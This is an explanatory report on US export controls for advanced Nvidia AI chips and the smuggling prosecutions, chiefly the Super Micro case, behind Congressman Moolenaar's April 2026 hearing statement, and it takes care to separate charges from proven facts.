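# The AI chip smuggling cases behind John Moolenaar's "pervasive threat" claim of April 2026

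## The April 2026 hearing, the export rules and what counts as smuggling

On 16 April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, opened a hearing on how Chinese companies obtain American artificial intelligence technology. His prepared text, published as *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), begins: "China's smuggling of advanced AI chips is a pervasive threat facing law enforcement." He said the Trump administration had broken up "multiple smuggling rings" in the previous twelve months. He described only one of them, a $2.5 billion case which the Department of Justice had announced in March and which involves a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. He said it "would be" the largest export control violation in US history, though the charges were still unproved.

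The committee's page for the hearing, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), lists three witnesses, all from think tanks: Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator; Yusuf Mahmood, director of AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute; and Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China centre. None was a prosecutor or export-control official. The hearing covered more than smuggling. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) sets out to explain how China acquires the technology through "both legal and illicit channels".

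That morning the House Select Committee on China had also released a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). One of its eight findings covers chip smuggling, and the others range from chipmaking equipment to the copying of American AI models. Each comes with a recommendation, mostly that Congress pass a particular bill, and Moolenaar closed his statement with the same request. The report and the statement are therefore advocacy as well as evidence. The committee also uses "steal" loosely, explaining that it covers some conduct that is plainly unlawful and some that exploits gaps the law does not cleanly reach. Still, the smuggling finding includes a dated list of six cases, which is the best clue to the rings Moolenaar had in mind.

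### The goods: GPUs and AI servers

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games. Training and running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a GPU does far faster than an ordinary processor because the work splits into many small calculations. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Four Nvidia chips recur in the smuggling cases. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. The H200 pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

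Large AI models need many GPUs working together. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell build AI servers by mounting GPUs, usually eight at a time, in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling. A data centre links hundreds or thousands of these servers. The difference between chip and server matters for smuggling because a few loose GPUs fit in a parcel, while a full server can weigh more than 100 kilograms and has a serial number that an inspector can check.

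Chinese buyers want these machines because the domestic supply is limited. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip when the House Select Committee on China wrote its report, is roughly comparable to the older H100. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

### How the licences work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the country's export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations give each controlled product a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the use.

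The regulations cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. A dealer who lawfully buys a server in Singapore still needs American permission to send it on to Shenzhen. The regulations apply even though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, because the United States claims jurisdiction over advanced chips produced abroad with American technology.

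China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Sending H100s to a Hong Kong warehouse therefore counts as exporting them to China, even if they go no further.

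An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS and names the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides under a published review policy. For years the policy for advanced chips bound for China was a "presumption of denial". The lawyer Dilyn Loveless wrote in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that in practice this meant automatic rejection for most applications. Under the milder alternative, case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application and may attach conditions.

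### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China, which cut off the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions whose slower chip-to-chip links kept them just within the limits. In October 2023, BIS issued a second rule that restricted those versions too. The rule added more products and more countries to the controls, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It took effect on 17 November 2023. Nvidia then released an even weaker chip, the H20, to keep its access to the Chinese market, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, from Tech Policy Press.

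On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and sales stopped. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to grant the licences. The licence requirement remained, although people often describe this as the lifting of the restriction.

A larger opening followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, moved the H200 and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the text in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold to customers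 in the United States. The buyer must screen its own remote users, and a laboratory must test the goods in the United States before export. The US government also takes a 25 per cent cut. Blackwell chips such as the B200 stayed off limits.

The rule's more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to re-export the same chips to China from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 can therefore go legally from an American laboratory to a licensed buyer in Beijing, but the same chip is contraband if it gets there through a Malaysian reseller without a licence.

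The legal channel also supplied few chips in 2026, so a buyer in China had little chance of lawfully getting H200s in large numbers. In January, press reports cited by the House committee suggested that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" by 14 July, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. The US was understood to allow each company 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, James wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026); Beijing was also rationing imports. By 18 November, Nvidia had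 stopped selling AI chips to China despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the receiving office is elsewhere. A Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent would be covered, for example. Two days later, in a statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar praised the administration for closing a "loophole", but a BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also traces the requirement to November 2023.

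The BIS guidance restated a rule that already existed but had become unclear to exporters. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that repeated parts of the earlier controls. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure which of the older provisions survived. The export-control analyst Chris McGuire, whom Tom's Hardware quoted in *US closes loophole*, argued that this non-enforcement had made the guidance necessary and had let Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy restricted chips. The text of the rules favours BIS, but McGuire's point matters if those purchases are to be prosecuted as smuggling. A criminal case requires proof that the buyer knew the conduct was illegal, and a year of mixed signals from the regulator makes that harder to prove. BIS let data centres that had received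 the chips without a licence go on using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

The newest change, an interim final rule from BIS (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026, seven months after Moolenaar spoke. It aims to stop companies from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Exporters now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient qualifies as American-headquartered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion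 in those five countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

### What smuggling is, and what it is not

Smuggling an AI chip means physically moving it, loose or inside a server, without the licence that US rules require for that country or recipient, while knowing that the shipment is unlawful. The smuggler nearly always lies about who the buyer is or where the goods are going. Prosecutors mostly charge it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which carries up to 20 years in prison for each wilful violation. They often add a charge under an older statute against smuggling goods out of the United States, which carries up to ten years. BIS can fine a careless exporter who did not know where the goods would end up, but a court can imprison only an exporter who knew the shipment was unlawful.

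Diversion and transshipment are easily confused. Diversion is sending a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the declared one without the required licence. Most chip smuggling works this way. Transshipment is moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. Freight companies do this lawfully every day, so a stop in Singapore or Bangkok does not prove smuggling without evidence that the paperwork hid the real destination.

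Much of China's access to American chips falls outside the definition of smuggling. This includes licensed H200 sales and sales of Nvidia's L20 and L2, which are just under the control thresholds. Chips installed abroad for Chinese customers are harder to classify because their status depends on who receives them. If a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary takes delivery, the exporter has needed a licence since November 2023. If a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent buys the servers but has Chinese customers, the exporter generally needed no licence until November 2026.

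Renting computing power over the internet was outside the controls for longer still. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence. The House committee complained in April 2026 that restrictions on cloud access were "non-existent".

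A Chinese firm renting Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre is hard to classify, and the committee gives a large example. Press reports linked ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to Aolani Cloud, which was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip. That is roughly twenty-five times the value of Aolani's hardware before the deal, which was reportedly around $100 million. The $2.5 billion figure happens to match the one Moolenaar gave for the Super Micro prosecution.

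Yet on the facts reported, the arrangement was lawful when he spoke. An exporter could ship B200s to a Malaysian data centre without a licence, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent. ByteDance would then use the chips over a network, which was not an export under the 2009 opinion, and no hardware entered China. If ByteDance turned out to own Aolani, the exporter would have needed a licence from the start. Flying the servers to Shenzhen without a licence would be an illegal re-export, and would clearly be smuggling.

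Since 19 November 2026 the same arrangement has required a licence. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000 and a B200 about 36,000, so roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s reach the limit. Aolani's reported 36,000 B200s would be about a hundred times the limit. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An exception for "commercial recommender" uses may be relevant to a company whose business is recommending videos. The rule also includes claims by BIS about whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable, so the status of past rentals may be disputed.

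Even a flagrant breach of the new rule would differ from chip smuggling, because the hardware stays in Malaysia, where an inspector can find it and an American seller can refuse to supply more. Counting such chips as smuggled would inflate the total. Moolenaar also distinguished the two in April. He described the Malaysian data centres as a way to "work around export controls" before turning to "outright chip smuggling", which is the subject of his opening sentence.

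### What a charge proves

Most of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from US criminal filings, and these differ greatly in how much they establish.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A judge, on a federal agent's sworn account | Probable cause | Grounds for an arrest or summons |
| Indictment | At least 12 members of a grand jury, who normally hear only the prosecution's side | Probable cause | Grounds for a trial |
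| Guilty plea | The defendant, before a judge who checks that the facts support it | Admission in court | The admitted offences, against that defendant |
| Conviction at trial | A unanimous jury, after hearing both sides | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The offences in the verdict |

An indictment requires only probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that the person committed the crime, and grand juries seldom refuse a prosecutor who asks for an indictment. The document can run to dozens of pages, with dates, prices and quoted messages, but everything in it is still an allegation. Agents can also seize a shipment on probable cause. The seizure shows that the goods existed and where they were, but not that any particular person broke the law.

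A guilty plea counts as a conviction once the judge accepts it. But defendants commonly plead guilty to some charges and have the rest dropped, and a plea by one member of a ring proves nothing in court against the others. When the House Select Committee on China described Operation Gatekeeper, one of the cases on its list, one defendant had pleaded guilty and two others faced charges not yet tested in court.

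Moolenaar called the people in the Super Micro case "alleged smugglers", but then stated as fact that they had used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto fake servers. In April 2026 that was an allegation in a pending case.

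## Which cases the statement covers

Moolenaar named one case, the Super Micro prosecution. His prepared text refers to "several cases over the past year" and then turns to that one. Nothing suggests that he added names when he spoke. Rosen (2026), who attended the hearing and wrote about it for the American Enterprise Institute, quotes him in almost the same words as the text. The news agency IANS, in Udaya News' *China chip smuggling threat alarms US panel*, has him pointing to multiple cases but specifies only the $2.5 billion one. IANS also omits "would be" from his description of that case, and so presents an unproved case as "the largest export control violation in US history". Any fuller list is therefore a reconstruction from his wording and other documents from around that time.

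### What his words require

Moolenaar credited the Trump administration with disrupting the rings, so each case has to be an American enforcement action. He made the statement on 16 April 2026, so "the past year" starts in about April 2025. The goods are advanced AI chips, loose or inside servers, and the destination is China. Failed attempts count, because he said the rings "sought to arm China". "Disrupted" is the vaguest word, and the minimum that fits it is an arrest or a criminal charge, whether or not agents recovered any chips. A conviction is not required, since Moolenaar called the people in his one example "alleged smugglers".

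On this reading, the statement covers US enforcement actions between roughly April 2025 and April 2026 against people accused of sending AI chips to China, or of trying to. Five publicly known cases fit. Two are named after alleged front companies, ALX Solutions in California and Janford Realtor in Florida. The third is Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department's name for a Texas investigation that centred on a company called Hao Global. The fourth is the Super Micro case. The fifth, which has no common name, is against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom prosecutors accuse of trying to buy servers for China through front companies in Thailand.

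| Case | Court | Made public | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Central District of California | August 2025 | Complaint against two people |
| Janford Realtor | Middle District of Florida | 20 November 2025 | Indictment of four people |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Southern District of Texas | December 2025 | Guilty pleas by one man and his company; two other men have pleaded not guilty and face trial |
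| Super Micro | Southern District of New York | 19 March 2026 | One guilty plea; three people under indictment, one of whom joined the case on 8 December 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | A federal district court | March 2026 | Charges against three people; decision on formal charges due by June 2026 |

By the time Moolenaar spoke, prosecutors in these cases had charged fifteen people and one company. In the Texas case, the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. The Wire China reported that the two other defendants had pleaded not guilty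 and would face a jury in Houston.

The New York case has progressed the most since the hearing. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor described in the indictment as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). His next court date is 3 May 2027, and the third original defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, was still at large at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips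 to China* (2026).

Less is known about the other three cases. In the Los Angeles case, the last step the Justice Department announced was the complaint and the arrest of the two defendants. Prosecutors normally have to follow a complaint with an indictment. TechRepublic reported in *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* that formal charges against Zheng, Kelly and English would "be decided by June", which suggests their case also began with a complaint.

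Some of these stages may be out of date, because a defendant in California or Florida may have pleaded guilty or won an important ruling since the announcements. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across five prosecutions, including the ones in Los Angeles and Tampa. It mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but identified the case only for Sun's plea.

### How well the evidence supports each case

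The best evidence for the list is the House Select Committee on China's report, which Moolenaar mentioned in his statement. Five of the report's six "recent cases" are the ones in the table, and the sixth is a police operation in Singapore.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee's list is the obvious place to find candidates. The report also had a different purpose, since it cites the six cases as proof of the "increased scale" of smuggling and never describes them as the rings that the Trump administration broke up. Other lists from the same months are a useful check, particularly those by people outside the committee.

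Alperovitch's written testimony for the same hearing describes four cases: Florida, Operation Gatekeeper, Super Micro and the conviction of a former Google engineer. It leaves out ALX Solutions and the Thailand case. Alperovitch was writing about "the last several months", which may explain why he omitted ALX Solutions, a case from August 2025. That time frame doesn't explain why he omitted the Thailand case, since those charges were less than seven weeks old.

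Two outside groups had also listed cases. The day after the Super Micro indictment became public, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), which grouped that case with the Florida and Texas ones. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips each country holds, keeps a table of alleged diversions. The table's April 2026 version includes Super Micro, Hao Global, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions.

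For the Florida case, there is also direct evidence from Moolenaar. On 20 November 2025, the day the charges became public, the House Select Committee on China released a statement in which he called the indictment "the latest example" of China defying American export controls. He also called for the Chip Security Act, a bill he had introduced that May, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. The April report recommends the same bill in response to its six smuggling cases. Evidently he had seen the Florida case as part of a series for months before that report, though he did not say which earlier examples he meant. His statement wrongly referred to three Chinese nationals, when the Justice Department had charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals.

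The evidence that the statement covers each of the five cases varies in strength. Super Micro is certain, because Moolenaar named it. The Florida case is nearly certain, and the Texas case appears in all of these lists. The evidence for including ALX Solutions is the committee's report and Epoch AI's table, but with only two defendants, it is the hardest of the five to call a "ring". The evidence for including the Thailand case is mainly the committee's report. "Multiple smuggling rings" would still be accurate if Moolenaar meant only the three best-supported cases.

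All five cases became public between August 2025 and March 2026, so starting "the past year" a few months earlier or later would not change which US cases from the committee's list it covers.

A bigger uncertainty is that Moolenaar may have known of cases that were not yet public. In the Texas investigation, for example, Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the Justice Department did not announce Operation Gatekeeper until December. An administration official could have briefed the committee in April 2026 on a similar case that was not yet on anybody's list.

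### Cases close to the line

Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking documents about Google's own AI chips, GPU systems and network cards. Nobody accused him of sending a chip to China. The committee also kept the case apart from its six smuggling cases and put it in a later finding on weak penalties, among what the report calls "software violations". It is still the most tempting case to add, because a jury convicted Ding in January 2026, well inside the period, and Alperovitch placed the case between Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro in his account of smuggling.

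Including Ding would have made the committee's smuggling list look stronger than it was, because a jury had convicted him, while the list recorded one guilty plea and no trials. The committee had called the verdict the first US conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or order a new trial on the trade-secret counts, but left the espionage counts for a later decision, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August the judge acquitted him of economic espionage because no rational jury could have found from the evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

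The case of Cadence Design Systems, a large American maker of chip-design software, also fits Moolenaar's statement poorly, because he was talking about finished AI chips. Unlike Ding's case, it does concern export controls. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate them and to pay more than $140 million, after its design tools reached a Chinese military university through front companies.

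The statement does not cover the Singapore case. Police there raided 22 locations in February 2025, arrested nine people and charged three over the diversion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The committee includes the case in its list of recent smuggling cases, between entries for August and November 2025. But Singapore's police made the arrests, so the Trump administration cannot take credit for them, and they did so fourteen months before the hearing. A looser reading of "the past year" would resolve only the timing problem.

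Moolenaar cannot have been referring to cases that began after April 2026, even if the alleged smuggling took place earlier. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in a server case, according to EconoTimes. In October, authorities arrested the head of a California technology company over $300 million worth of servers (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) identifies him as Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer. Both cases may help show how common smuggling is, but they don't help identify the rings Moolenaar meant.

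When Moolenaar spoke in April 2026, no US prosecutor had charged Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, so it did not meet the test for the list. Epoch AI already included it that month in a table of alleged diversions, which draws on investigative journalism as well as indictments. The superseding indictment of 8 December in the Super Micro case now alleges that Shao was working on Megaspeed's behalf. The Intelligencer's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, called this the administration's "most definitive allegation to date" about the company. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists Shao, Liaw and Chang as defendants, but not Megaspeed. The allegations about Megaspeed therefore belong to the Super Micro case, and counting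 it as a sixth ring would count some of the same servers twice.

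## The Super Micro case: a buyer that passed the servers on

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment in *United States v. Liaw*, the only case Moolenaar described in his statement. They accused three men of conspiring to send Super Micro's AI servers to China without a licence, by selling them to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the final user. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, then 71, was a co-founder of Super Micro, a board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

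The charging papers name neither company. They refer to the seller as "the U.S. Manufacturer", which eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* and other news reports identified as Super Micro, and to the buyer as "Company-1". Prosecutors describe Company-1 as what investigators call a pass-through buyer, a company that poses as the final user of servers and forwards them to someone else. Company-1 ordered and received real servers, and the alleged lie was about where they went next.

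### From purchase order to unmarked box

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the prosecutors' account, which no jury has tested. In that account, the business began with customers in China, whose brokers worked closely with Liaw and Chang. The two men then directed certain executives at Company-1 to order GPU servers from Super Micro, supposedly for Company-1's own use.

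Super Micro had to approve the allocation of servers internally. To get that approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents and sent false messages that presented Company-1 as the end user. As long as these were believed, the sales appeared to need no licence and BIS had no application to review. Naming the real customers would have required a licence application with almost no chance of approval.

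Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly used a shipping and logistics company to repackage the servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Prosecutors say the participants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide all this from Super Micro's compliance staff and the US authorities.

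The alleged crime starts before the last leg, although that leg is the easiest to recognise as smuggling. US export rules treat goods that pass through one country on the way to another as exports to their real destination. If Liaw and Chang knew that a server was bound for China when it left the United States, it needed a licence at that point, regardless of the Taiwanese and Southeast Asian paperwork.

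### The dummy servers

Both Super Micro and the US government could ask to see the servers that had been sent to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants so staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, replicas allegedly filled a rented warehouse in place of servers that had already left for China.

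Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again when Commerce Department officials carried out a post-shipment verification, an inspection after export to check whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. Before the officials arrived, Sun and another broker, identified only as "Broker-1", allegedly unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the machines and boxes, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two doing this, and the Justice Department published some of the images.

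In April, Moolenaar linked the case to a Super Micro co-founder and said the "alleged smugglers" used the hair dryer, so a listener could easily conclude that Liaw had moved the labels. Prosecutors accuse Liaw and the others of staging dummy servers, but they describe only Sun and Broker-1 with the hair dryer.

The relabelling matters beyond this case because serial numbers are one of the main advantages inspectors have with complete servers, and a sticker can be moved to another machine. An inspector can expose a replica by switching it on and reading the serial numbers stored in the GPUs, but that takes electricity, time and expertise, and is awkward in a warehouse full of packed boxes. The Justice Department describes the second staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but gives no result for either check, so it is unclear whether the replicas fooled the inspectors.

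### $2.5 billion bought, $510 million diverted

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the total for purchases, not for diversion, though people often merge the two figures.

The figures also cover different goods and periods. The $2.5 billion includes servers that Super Micro assembled outside the United States, while the $510 million counts only those assembled in the country. The $510 million covers about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly ran over two years, yet it equals a fifth of Company-1's total purchases. If prosecutors are right, the scheme was diverting servers very quickly by the spring of 2025.

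Prosecutors clearly believe that more than $510 million worth reached China. The Justice Department wrote of "massive quantities" of servers, and its account of the dummy servers implies that most of what Company-1 should have been storing was gone. In the subtitle of its announcement, the department also accused the three men of conspiring to divert "billions of dollars' worth", but a conspiracy charge describes what people agreed to do, which may be more than they did. Based on the March papers, the amount diverted could be anywhere from about $510 million to the full $2.5 billion, and prosecutors had given a figure only for the low end.

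At the hearing, Moolenaar presented this as a $2.5 billion case without making this distinction, which affects his claim that it "would be" the largest export control violation in US history. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei roughly $1.1 billion worth of hard drives. By value of goods, the Super Micro case would be larger than Seagate's if most of Company-1's servers went to China, but the $510 million alone would not make it so.

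Later accounts were even less precise about what the $2.5 billion covered. Epoch AI described the defendants as accused of diverting $2.5 billion "in Nvidia chips" to a pass-through entity. This correctly describes the transfer to Company-1 but treats the price of whole servers as the price of the chips inside them. In December, ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) gave $2.5 billion as the value of the servers in the scheme to divert goods to China. *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (Shalev, 2026) reported that prosecutors say Liaw and Chang moved about that much to China. Both articles covered a new indictment, so prosecutors may by then have adopted the larger figure themselves, which would be a bigger allegation than the one they quantified in March.

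The number of servers is uncertain too. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Washington version of the U.S. Department of Justice's March announcement, quotes the head of the FBI's New York office accusing the men of diverting "hundreds of servers". The New York version of the quotation has "significant quantities" instead. The vaguer wording is probably safer, because "hundreds" is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas and would put the price of each server in the $510 million batch above half a million dollars.

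### One plea, two fugitives and a trial to come

In March prosecutors charged each of the three men with separate counts of conspiring to break the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The smuggling and fraud counts carry up to five years in prison each, far less than the export control count. To convict on charges like these, a jury has to find that the defendant knowingly joined an agreement to break the law, but it does not have to decide how many servers reached China. A conviction of Liaw would therefore not necessarily settle either of the dollar figures.

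Sun is the only one whose guilt is established. He pleaded guilty in October to four counts, one more than he had faced in March, so prosecutors must have added a charge before the plea. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), the offences he admitted include conspiring to violate export control laws. The plea is not evidence against Liaw, but Sun could testify against him.

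Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial before Judge Edgardo Ramos. His next court date is in May 2027. Chang and Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive whom prosecutors added to the case in December, are fugitives. The Associated Press reported that Shao was believed to be in China. Unless one of them is caught or surrenders, Liaw is likely to be the only person to contest the charges in court.

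Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In their account, it is a victim of deception, since the false documents and replicas were meant to mislead its compliance staff. Super Micro said in March that it was cooperating fully with the investigation and that the defendants' actions violated its policies. Its position is still uncomfortable because one of the alleged deceivers was a co-founder who sat on the board, and the company made about $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1. US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, so the prosecutors' decision not to charge Super Micro is not a finding that it did nothing wrong.

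### Who Company-1 may be

Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026) used that reporting in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* to check whether OBON could have been the real user. He calculated that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. OBON, a little-known company, would have had to occupy a large part of the country's data centres.

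That comparison doesn't prove diversion, because a buyer can order equipment before it has anywhere to put it. But a seller could have made the comparison before shipping anything, without access to the buyer's warehouse and without relying on labels or documents that the buyer could fake.

Bloomberg also reported in May 2026 that US officials suspected smugglers of sending Nvidia chips through Thailand to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Neither OBON nor Alibaba is a defendant or is named in the March charging papers. The identification of Company-1 and the suspicion about Alibaba therefore have a weaker basis than the rest of the case. Prosecutors presented their account of the orders, the repackaging and the replicas to a grand jury and will have to prove enough of it at trial to convict Liaw, but they have not publicly committed to proving who the customers in the Bloomberg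 reports were.

### Megaspeed, a buyer with real data centres

Megaspeed, which became part of the case in December 2026, is harder to classify than Company-1. According to Thairath Online, it is a cloud company registered in Singapore that operates data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents Nvidia chips to clients including Alibaba. Renting chips outside China to Chinese customers was generally legal before November 2026. Megaspeed therefore had a plausible use for many GPUs, and having Chinese customers does not show that it smuggled any.

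The company was founded in 2023. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 GPUs, according to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half the GPUs were from the Blackwell generation, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

Nobody outside Megaspeed seems sure who owns it. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times investigation, traced its origin to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm backed by state investors. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, described "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China. Grunewald recounted that New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and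 took the company's Malaysian business as collateral.

Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer. This is surprising because the legality of the sales depends on who owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, exporters needed licences for every controlled chip they sent it, including chips that never left Malaysia. A loan from Alibaba or a director in China would be a reason to check where the parent was headquartered, but wouldn't prove it was in China.

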